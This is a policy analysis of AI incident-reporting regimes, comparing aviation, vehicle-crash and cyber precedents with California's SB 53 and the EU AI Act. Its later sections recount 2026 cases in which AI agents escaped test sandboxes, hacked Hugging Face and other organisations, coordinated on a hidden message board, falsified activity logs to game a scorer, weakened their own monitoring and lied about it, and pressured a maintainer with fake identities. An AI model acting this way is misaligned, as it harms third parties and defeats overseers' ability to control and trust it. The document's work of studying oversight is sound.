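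By 2023 NASA had received more than two million reports, or roughly 40,000 a year. Some contained information that the authorities could not get anywhere else. But reporting is voluntary, so the totals do not show how common a hazard is. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more candid, and a fall is just as ambiguous. Reports can alert the authorities to a hazard, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety.

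It is harder to say which later decisions changed. Wei and Heim conclude that the FAA's voluntary systems "successfully enabled safety learning" and that this system regularly produces feedback on hazards, but they do not trace a particular regulation to it. In the best-regarded precedent, then, the first step of the learning argument (a rule produces information) is much better documented than the last (policy changes).

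The FAA's system is also hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar one for trains and also had NASA run it. Only 23 of the country's 800 railroad companies took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data, and they have almost no labor unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programs. If an AI agency built relations with AI companies as close as those the FAA built with airlines, that could also look like regulatory capture.

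AI has one advantage over rail in that fewer companies are involved. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. A voluntary system would cover nearly the whole frontier if all five took part, but officials would lose information on about a fifth of it if one refused.

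A legal duty to report solves the problem of participation, but it can make reports less candid. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems succeed both in learning from accidents and in punishing those responsible, because people who fear a penalty say less. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The usual solution is two separate systems, with mandatory reports to a regulator about serious harm and voluntary, protected reports to someone else about near misses. The American state AI laws have mainly set up mandatory reporting.

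### Crashes of automated vehicles

The closest precedent for AI reporting laws is a June 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that required car makers and operators to report crashes of automated vehicles. As with AI models, the technology was changing quickly and the companies held most of the data. NHTSA's existing reporting system was of little use for tracking these crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the older reports came only once a quarter, covered deaths and injuries only if somebody had alleged a defect, and did not show whether a vehicle had an automated system.

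The order covers self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets one of several simple tests, such as an airbag going off or someone going to the hospital. Companies must report even unverified allegations. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted a broad and objective definition so that companies would not have to make "subjective judgment calls". California's test for deception by a model does require such a judgment, because the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

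The order produced a lot of information at little cost. NHTSA expects about 9,574 submissions a year from 110 companies, including about 445 updates to earlier reports. It estimates that labor costs the whole industry about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 per submission.

In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an analysis for NHTSA, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in the reports on self-driving vehicles. Cars and other light vehicles had 148 crashes in 2022, 495 in 2024 and 434 in just the first half of 2025. The share involving a vehicle with no safety driver rose from 14% in 2022 to 89% in 2025, as companies removed safety drivers.

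Crash totals alone could easily mislead a reader. In about 60% of the crashes with the automated system engaged, the vehicle was standing still. In 97% of the 446 rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the automated one. The rising totals also do not show whether the technology became more dangerous, because companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges, a company with more crashes than its rival may simply have more vehicles on the road. AI reporting laws have the same weakness if officials learn the number of incidents but not how much the companies used their models.

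#### What the crash reports missed

Some crashes are never reported to NHTSA. Private owners drive most of the cars that have driver assistance, and a maker whose cars transmit little data may not hear about a crash unless the owner complains. A maker with better data can therefore look less safe. In a letter to the agency about Tesla, Senator Markey's office argued that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so the worst crashes may be among those missing.

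A company can also leave the most important fact out of its report. In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's written report the next day did not mention the dragging, according to the consent order between the company and NHTSA, although Cruise had given the agency a video of the whole event earlier that day. The company paid $1.5 million for its incomplete reporting, as Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*. By then California had revoked its license and Cruise had recalled all 950 of its cars. Those consequences followed from the crash, and there is little reason to attribute them to the written report.

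In 2026, NHTSA decided not to require companies to report near misses, saying that this would increase the burden. It had also found that reports of minor collisions rarely gave it anything to act on. This suggests that a wider reporting duty isn't always better, but minor collisions are a poor guide to how much an agency could learn from a serious near miss, such as a car almost hitting a child.

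#### What the crash reports changed

The reports did change what the agency investigated. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system handles poor visibility, after four crashes that companies had reported under the order. By the time it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA says reports on driver-assistance systems have informed "numerous" investigations.

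Turning crash reports into findings takes a lot of work. When NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, it reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The remaining 467 showed patterns, including 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. An office with the same reports but no engineers would have learned much less. NHTSA can also demand more information and, if it finds a safety defect, get unsafe vehicles fixed or taken off the road. When an agency has these powers, a report can be brief because it only has to identify what to investigate. Cal OES receives similarly brief reports but has no such powers under SB 53.

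NHTSA also used the reports to improve the order. It originally required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. It found that its staff often did not follow up for several days, and that companies usually called about the worst crashes anyway, so in 2025 it extended the deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and told companies with no crashes to stop filing monthly reports saying so. The agency estimated that the yearly burden fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

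Politics may also have played a part. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) cites a Reuters report that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the program. Consumer Reports welcomed the program's survival but said that the changes dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that report too few crashes. Still, the order has outlasted a change of administration, and NHTSA now plans to make it a permanent regulation.

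### The cyber reporting law that has yet to begin

Congress's attempt to learn about cyberattacks has gone much worse. The government had long relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. Concern about this grew after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, requires companies in critical industries to report substantial attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But this duty does not begin until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a rule defining which companies and attacks are covered.

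CISA published a proposal in April 2024. Companies objected that it covered too many of them, duplicated other federal rules, and defined an incident in a way that would "flood CISA with low-impact reporting", according to an alert by the law firm Wiley, republished on Mondaq. The complaint about duplication had some force, since Wei and Heim count at least 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. By August 2025 CISA had postponed the final rule to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025), and it missed its legal deadline of October 2025. A lapse in funding for its parent department delayed the public meetings on the rule, and the next target was September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

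The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 10, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four and a half years after the law passed, no company had filed a report required by it. In that time, officials missed whatever companies chose not to report voluntarily and had no mandatory company reports to use in their decisions.

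In the invented example, waiting under light rules was worthwhile only if it took up less than 37.5% of the period that mattered. A wait as long as this one would be worthwhile only if the decision covered more than twelve years. Such a wait may be tolerable for protecting pipelines, but it is hard to defend for frontier AI, where the models that officials are asking about may be obsolete within a year.

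CISA had some reason to be cautious about definitions, however. Wei and Heim describe state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches unless the stolen data was encrypted. Companies failed to report thefts in which the attackers had also taken the encryption key, which made the encryption useless. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The same research found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. A well-drafted reporting requirement can therefore do some good even if officials learn nothing from the reports.

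Khan compares the cyber law to the term "critical safety incident" in AI policy and warns that a federal AI framework could stall in the same way. California avoided this delay by defining the term in the statute. SB 53's reporting duty began about three months after the governor signed the law, but only the legislature can change the narrow definition.

The crash order shows that an agency can start quickly and revise its first definition later. NHTSA began with broad, simple triggers, received its first reports within weeks, and amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025 as it learned which ones were useful. It could do this because Congress had already given it the power to demand reports. Wei and Heim suggest a similar approach for individual incidents, in which a company sends a short report soon after discovering a serious incident and adds the details after investigating.

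## What have governments received through the official channels?

The public knows very little about what frontier developers have sent to governments under these laws. In the clearest example, OpenAI told the European AI Office that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. California had a reporting portal open at the time, but state officials say the law did not require OpenAI to use it.

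### California's portal

The portal run by the center accepts both incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments, according to Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The page gives no count of either.

At a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had come in through the portal, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director for homeland security, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met SB 53's threshold, but he did not say whether any reports had come in.

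That answer is consistent with an empty portal or with one containing reports that Snow did not feel free to discuss. He had said earlier, in his opening statement, that Cal OES "can receive" quarterly summaries from large developers and that these "will assist" it in spotting patterns of risk. His wording suggests that the channel had not yet produced much, but the tenses in an opening statement are weak evidence. He was clearer that the break-ins had come to light through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation". His office had since briefed developers on their duties under SB 53, which by then had been in force for seven months.

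Bauer-Kahan, who chairs a committee responsible for AI legislation, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark shows that she did not know whether companies were following the state's main AI safety law, which is a poor result for a law meant to inform policymakers. It is not evidence that any company broke the law. She also thought that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

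Her account of the law was partly mistaken. She said a loss of control had to be reported only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but the law requires a report once a loss of control has injured anyone.

The first official information on incident reports should come in Cal OES's first yearly report to the legislature. That report is due January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports. It doesn't have to mention the internal-use summaries, so legislators may still not learn whether companies are sending them.

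### The European AI Office

The European Union's duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the institute describes what OpenAI did about three incidents in 2026:

- It reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office.
- It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.
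- It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

There does not appear to be a public count of reports from other companies. OpenAI's report is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell how much it added to what the company had already announced.

LawAI suspects that unclear wording explains some of the missing reports. Legislators wrote the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning products built for particular uses, before they added rules for the general models underneath them. The definition includes serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so even a very costly theft of data might not count. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts or make clear whether a breach counts when the model is the attacker,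 as LawAI thinks it should.

The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, on July 9, during the incident. LawAI considers that model's involvement the more natural reason for a report. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

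American officials might eventually learn from these European reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, and recommends that the United States set up such an arrangement.

### New York, Illinois and the Commerce Department

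New York and Illinois have received nothing under their laws, because neither state's reporting duty begins until January 1, 2027.

The Commerce Department started earlier, under President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to report on new models even when nothing had gone wrong. The department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed quarterly reports that September, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final. Companies reported to the government rather than to the public, and it is unclear how many did so or what officials learned. Those reports could show whether officials learn more from routine reports on training and testing than from waiting for accidents, which would help anyone trying to improve the state laws choose between the two approaches.

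### Published incident records in 24 countries

Public records of AI incident reporting are uncommon elsewhere too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the study for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. The researchers used laws, official announcements and other public documents to check each country against 130 yes-or-no indicators.

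Six of the indicators concern incident reporting:

- an official channel for reports
- a legal duty to report
- coverage of near misses
- formal arrangements for passing information between institutions or to the public
- an official record, published since January 2024, of the receipt, handling or reporting of a specific AI incident
- an official response to an incident listed in a public database

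The study sorts countries into five tiers on this subject. To reach either of the top two, a country must have a channel, a legal duty and a published record. Only about a quarter of the countries, or roughly six, had reached those tiers by August 31, 2026. About two-thirds reached the top two tiers for monitoring AI risks, and more than half did for laws and policies.

At least a quarter of countries have published records. The share may be higher, because a country that has records but no legal duty falls into a lower tier. The researchers also warn that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it.

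In another way the figure is too generous, because an official record of "handling" an incident counts even if officials learned about it from a newspaper. The study also defines an AI incident broadly enough to include injuries, property losses and rights violations that have nothing to do with frontier models. So even a country in the top tier may never have received a report from a frontier developer. The study shows that most governments have made little public, but it cannot show what they hold in confidence.

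### Why has California published so little?

There are four plausible explanations for the silence in California, and more than one may be true. Each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Nothing serious happened | Outside investigators search the companies' records and find no serious incidents |
| The threshold is too high | Serious incidents become public and officials say the law did not cover them, or a company reports the same incident under a broader law |
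| Companies are not complying | An investigation or an insider reveals an incident that met the definition but went unreported, or an internal-use assessment that a large developer never summarized for the state |
| Reports exist but are secret | Cal OES publishes a count, or its yearly report describes incidents that were not publicly known |

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

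The best evidence supports the high threshold as the explanation. Besides Snow's statement about OpenAI, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The site also reported that the law did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later. OpenAI's report to Brussels shows that it was willing to tell a regulator about the breach. If it filed nothing in California, the narrower law is a more likely reason than a wish to hide the event.

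It is less certain that Cal OES was right about the threshold. When Snow said that OpenAI's breach fell below it, the company had not finished its own investigation, and its representative told the same hearing that he could not yet say definitively how the breach should be classified under the law. Nobody had been hurt, so the breach could have qualified only under the clause on deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the models had arguably deceived OpenAI and that the test was arguably not designed to elicit such behavior, but they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, a METR report in late August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

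This made the case for deception much stronger. Whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a harder question, and the law offers little guidance on it. Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, because the harm fell so far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. Someone could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents attacking a real company without instructions is the kind of warning the clause should cover.

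It is also somewhat unclear which models the law covers. SB 53 requires incident reports only about frontier models, and LawAI notes that public data do not show whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model, to train the internal model. Anthropic's representative told the August hearing that one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, more of the dangerous incidents could fall outside the law solely because the models involved are below the threshold.

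A more basic problem with the threshold, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that a company often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk until someone has investigated it. The company therefore has to know the answer before the law requires it to send the report that would help officials find out.

Nothing made public so far shows that a company withheld a report that SB 53 required. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach, which may turn up more. But the internal-use summaries would be a better test of compliance than the incident reports, because a company may owe a summary even when nothing has gone wrong. Two full quarters had passed by the August hearing, so a large developer that had assessed its internal use and was following the standard schedule should have sent at least one summary. The number of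 companies that had done so would have been a simple answer to Bauer-Kahan's question, and Cal OES could probably release it without revealing anything sensitive.

California could hold incident reports or summaries that the public doesn't know about, because SB 53 exempts both from public records requests. If the January report lists no incidents, the state almost certainly has no undisclosed incident reports that it has reviewed, but that won't be evidence either way about the summaries.

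### The incentive not to look

A company might also comply fully and still tell the state very little. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of risks from internal use but sets no minimum standard for those assessments, so LawAI concludes that a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing the risks less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that companies have a reason to skip assessments or do them badly if only an assessment can trigger a reporting duty and the law sets no minimum standard.

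The 15-day deadline for incident reports creates a similar incentive, because it starts when the developer discovers the incident. What a company discovers depends partly on how hard it looks. After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. A company that never ran such a search could honestly say that it knew of no incidents.

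Companies can exploit this incentive only to a limited extent. A large developer would break the law if it promised careful monitoring in its safety framework and then stopped. Companies also have their own reasons to find out when their models misbehave, such as protecting their computers and customers. The incentive is therefore more likely to produce modest promises and shallow assessments than deliberate ignorance.

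LawAI proposes two remedies. California could require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and it could replace the internal-use summaries with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk. The quarterly reports would have to cover a risk even if the company had not chosen to study it, though the state would still need a way to judge their quality.

The invented example from the previous section shows how much underreporting matters. Under the wide duty, a government that began at even odds could relax its rules after hearing nothing, because silence lowered the chance of frequent containment failures to 11%. Now suppose that companies miss or withhold half of the reports they should file. The chance of a report falls from 90% to 45% if failures are frequent and from 20% to 10% if they are rare, and silence leaves the probability of frequent failures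 at

(0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.38

This is above one in three, and light rules are the better choice only below that level, so the government would keep strict rules whether or not it received a report. The reporting duty would therefore have no value as information, even with a broad definition and half the expected reports arriving. Receiving no reports would justify relaxing the rules only if companies detected and reported more than 62.5% of the incidents they should.

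## How did the AI break-ins of 2026 become known?

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to notice the break-in, when its AI-assisted monitoring flagged it. On July 16, 2026, the company announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems earlier that week and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack from beginning to end. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. After the intrusion was flagged, Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

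Hugging Face could describe the attack in some detail, but it did not know whose model was behind it. Its staff first tried to investigate using commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to a freely available model running on their own computers. SB 53 played no part, because its reporting duty applies to companies that develop frontier models, not to the companies those models attack.

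### OpenAI's admission

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity inside the company. On July 20, its investigators connected that activity to the Hugging Face attack, and on July 21 OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

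OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had run the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased internal model, got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

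OpenAI published this only a day after making the connection, but its first account gave few details. The company credited its own security team with discovering the activity and did not mention that there had been earlier warnings. On July 28, OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. On August 5, its researchers revealed that the agents had been helping one another through an internal message board without the company's knowledge, as Fortune (2026) reported.

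Hugging Face had already published its findings and gone to law enforcement when OpenAI disclosed the breach, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. OpenAI might have disclosed the breach anyway, but the case is poor evidence of what a developer would do if its victim had noticed nothing.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. Its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the coverage in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* show that the trouble had started two months before the attack:

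- **May 12:** During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. The service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.
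- **July 4 and 5:** The agents' heavy activity knocked out the shared service. The security team opened an incident and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed its tests.
- **July 8:** Agents set up a new message board.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 13 to 19:** Agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

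OpenAI's staff had therefore seen forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The second and third steps of the learning argument require information to reach people who can act on it and understand it, and similar steps failed here inside a single company with plenty of technical expertise.

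The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI also looked for causes. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. Forlini notes that OpenAI omitted the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

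### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let in two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who spent six days at the company without taking payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and about 1.2 million message board entries.

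About 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents often recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. The investigators also corrected the public account of the motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

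The terms of the investigation excluded OpenAI's own conduct. The investigation covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, and focused on the last week. That period left out the signs in May and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's network. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the compromise extended, or whether the company had investigated and responded well. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly addressed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

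The public therefore relies on OpenAI alone for information about the missed warnings, the most embarrassing part of the story. The company deserves credit for publishing them, but nobody independent has checked whether the list is complete or investigated why the staff on call let the test continue.

The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it took out some details of how it had trained the unreleased model. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI to analyze it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

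### Did the breach meet California's definition?

The breach does not fit three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, because they require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and it caused none. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, since they spent days attacking another company without OpenAI's knowledge, but nobody was hurt.

The remaining clause, on deception, has four elements. One is that the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries, though all the falsification they found was small in scale. Whenever the agents gave a reason for wanting to tamper, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a human. But OpenAI ran the scorer, and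 a false record can mislead anyone who reads it, so this element is arguably met.

The deception must also have served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which is harder to show. The agents got past OpenAI's controls mostly by exploiting software flaws, which is not deception in itself, and they falsified records to get a better score. The state could argue that those records were part of OpenAI's monitoring, though the company could answer that grading a test is not monitoring.

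The third element is that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This element is arguably met too, because ExploitGym measures skill at hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

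Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, and also pointed out that most improvements in AI make a model potentially more dangerous. OpenAI's description of the incident in August lends support to the opposite view. It called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. But OpenAI could believe this without believing that its agents had become materially more likely to kill 50 people.

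The law would also have required a report only if the models were large enough to count as frontier models. OpenAI has since said the unreleased model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the law is less likely to cover only one of them.

Snow, the Cal OES official, said in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters. Arnold and Llerena had written earlier that the answer seemed "far from clear". Snow's conclusion is defensible on the evidence published since, mainly because of the second and fourth elements, but a court could disagree.

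A mandatory report might not have added much to what OpenAI had already published. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4. By then the company had published its first account and two sets of updates, which contained far more than the short statement SB 53 requires. Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

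### The other cases

Prompted by OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching its test logs on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

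Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April. If Hugging Face had not noticed either, OpenAI might have taken longer to find its own breach, and Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to start looking.

In August, while collecting records for a METR investigation, Anthropic's staff found a set of test runs that the first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

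By September it had changed its view of the incidents. In July it had said that, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures (failures to make a model behave as its developer intends). After closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published quickly and later had to revise their explanations of their models' behavior.

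A government office found the next case in its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst episode, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it, but that person refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not a containment failure. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the public report to August 4.

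SB 53's deception clause would probably not cover the incident at AISI, even though the deception was much plainer than in the Hugging Face case. The clause covers only deception of the model's developer, and the agent deceived strangers.

Meta's case came out a day later. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported on August 5 that Meta had confirmed the incident and that a configuration error had caused it. The Information also covered the incident in an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta's spokesperson promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) responded with a letter calling for federal disclosure obligations.

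Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

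By then OpenAI had begun to disclose its agents' misbehavior more regularly. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) counts 19 published cases by October 16, most from May or June. Four days later the company described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. That episode looks closer to SB 53's clause on deception than the Hugging Face breach does, because an agent misled its own developer about its monitoring. To qualify, it would still have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI said the behavior might be benign.

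The table lists these cases roughly in the order they became public. It includes a separate OpenAI incident from July, mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. It leaves out the flooding of RubyGems, which the previous section described. It also leaves out an April test in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out, although KQED reports that the model went further than asked.

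| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it | Part played by a reporting law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: unreleased model escapes its test environment and posts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | By July 20 | July 20 | OpenAI | None known |
| Anthropic: three incidents at three organizations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic, after searching its logs | None; SB 53 did not cover them, according to Mission Local |
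| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act against real people and organizations | July 25 to 28 | August 4 | AISI | None known |
| Meta: model hacks another company | By August 5 | August 5 | Meta and the press | None; SB 53 did not cover it, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI: German website | May | September | Reuters | None; SB 53 did not cover it, according to Mission Local |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | September 9 | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | None known |
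| Google: models enter three companies' systems | By September | September | Google and the press | None known |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | After the government learned of it in September | The press, by November | None known; OpenAI has not said whether it told the European AI Office |
| OpenAI: 19 published cases, which may include some of those above | Mostly May and June | By October 16 | OpenAI | None known |
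| OpenAI: two cases of weakened monitoring | Shortly before October 20 | October 20 | OpenAI | None known |

### The attorneys general

State attorneys general have used legal powers that don't depend on an incident-reporting law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reports that they had little success.

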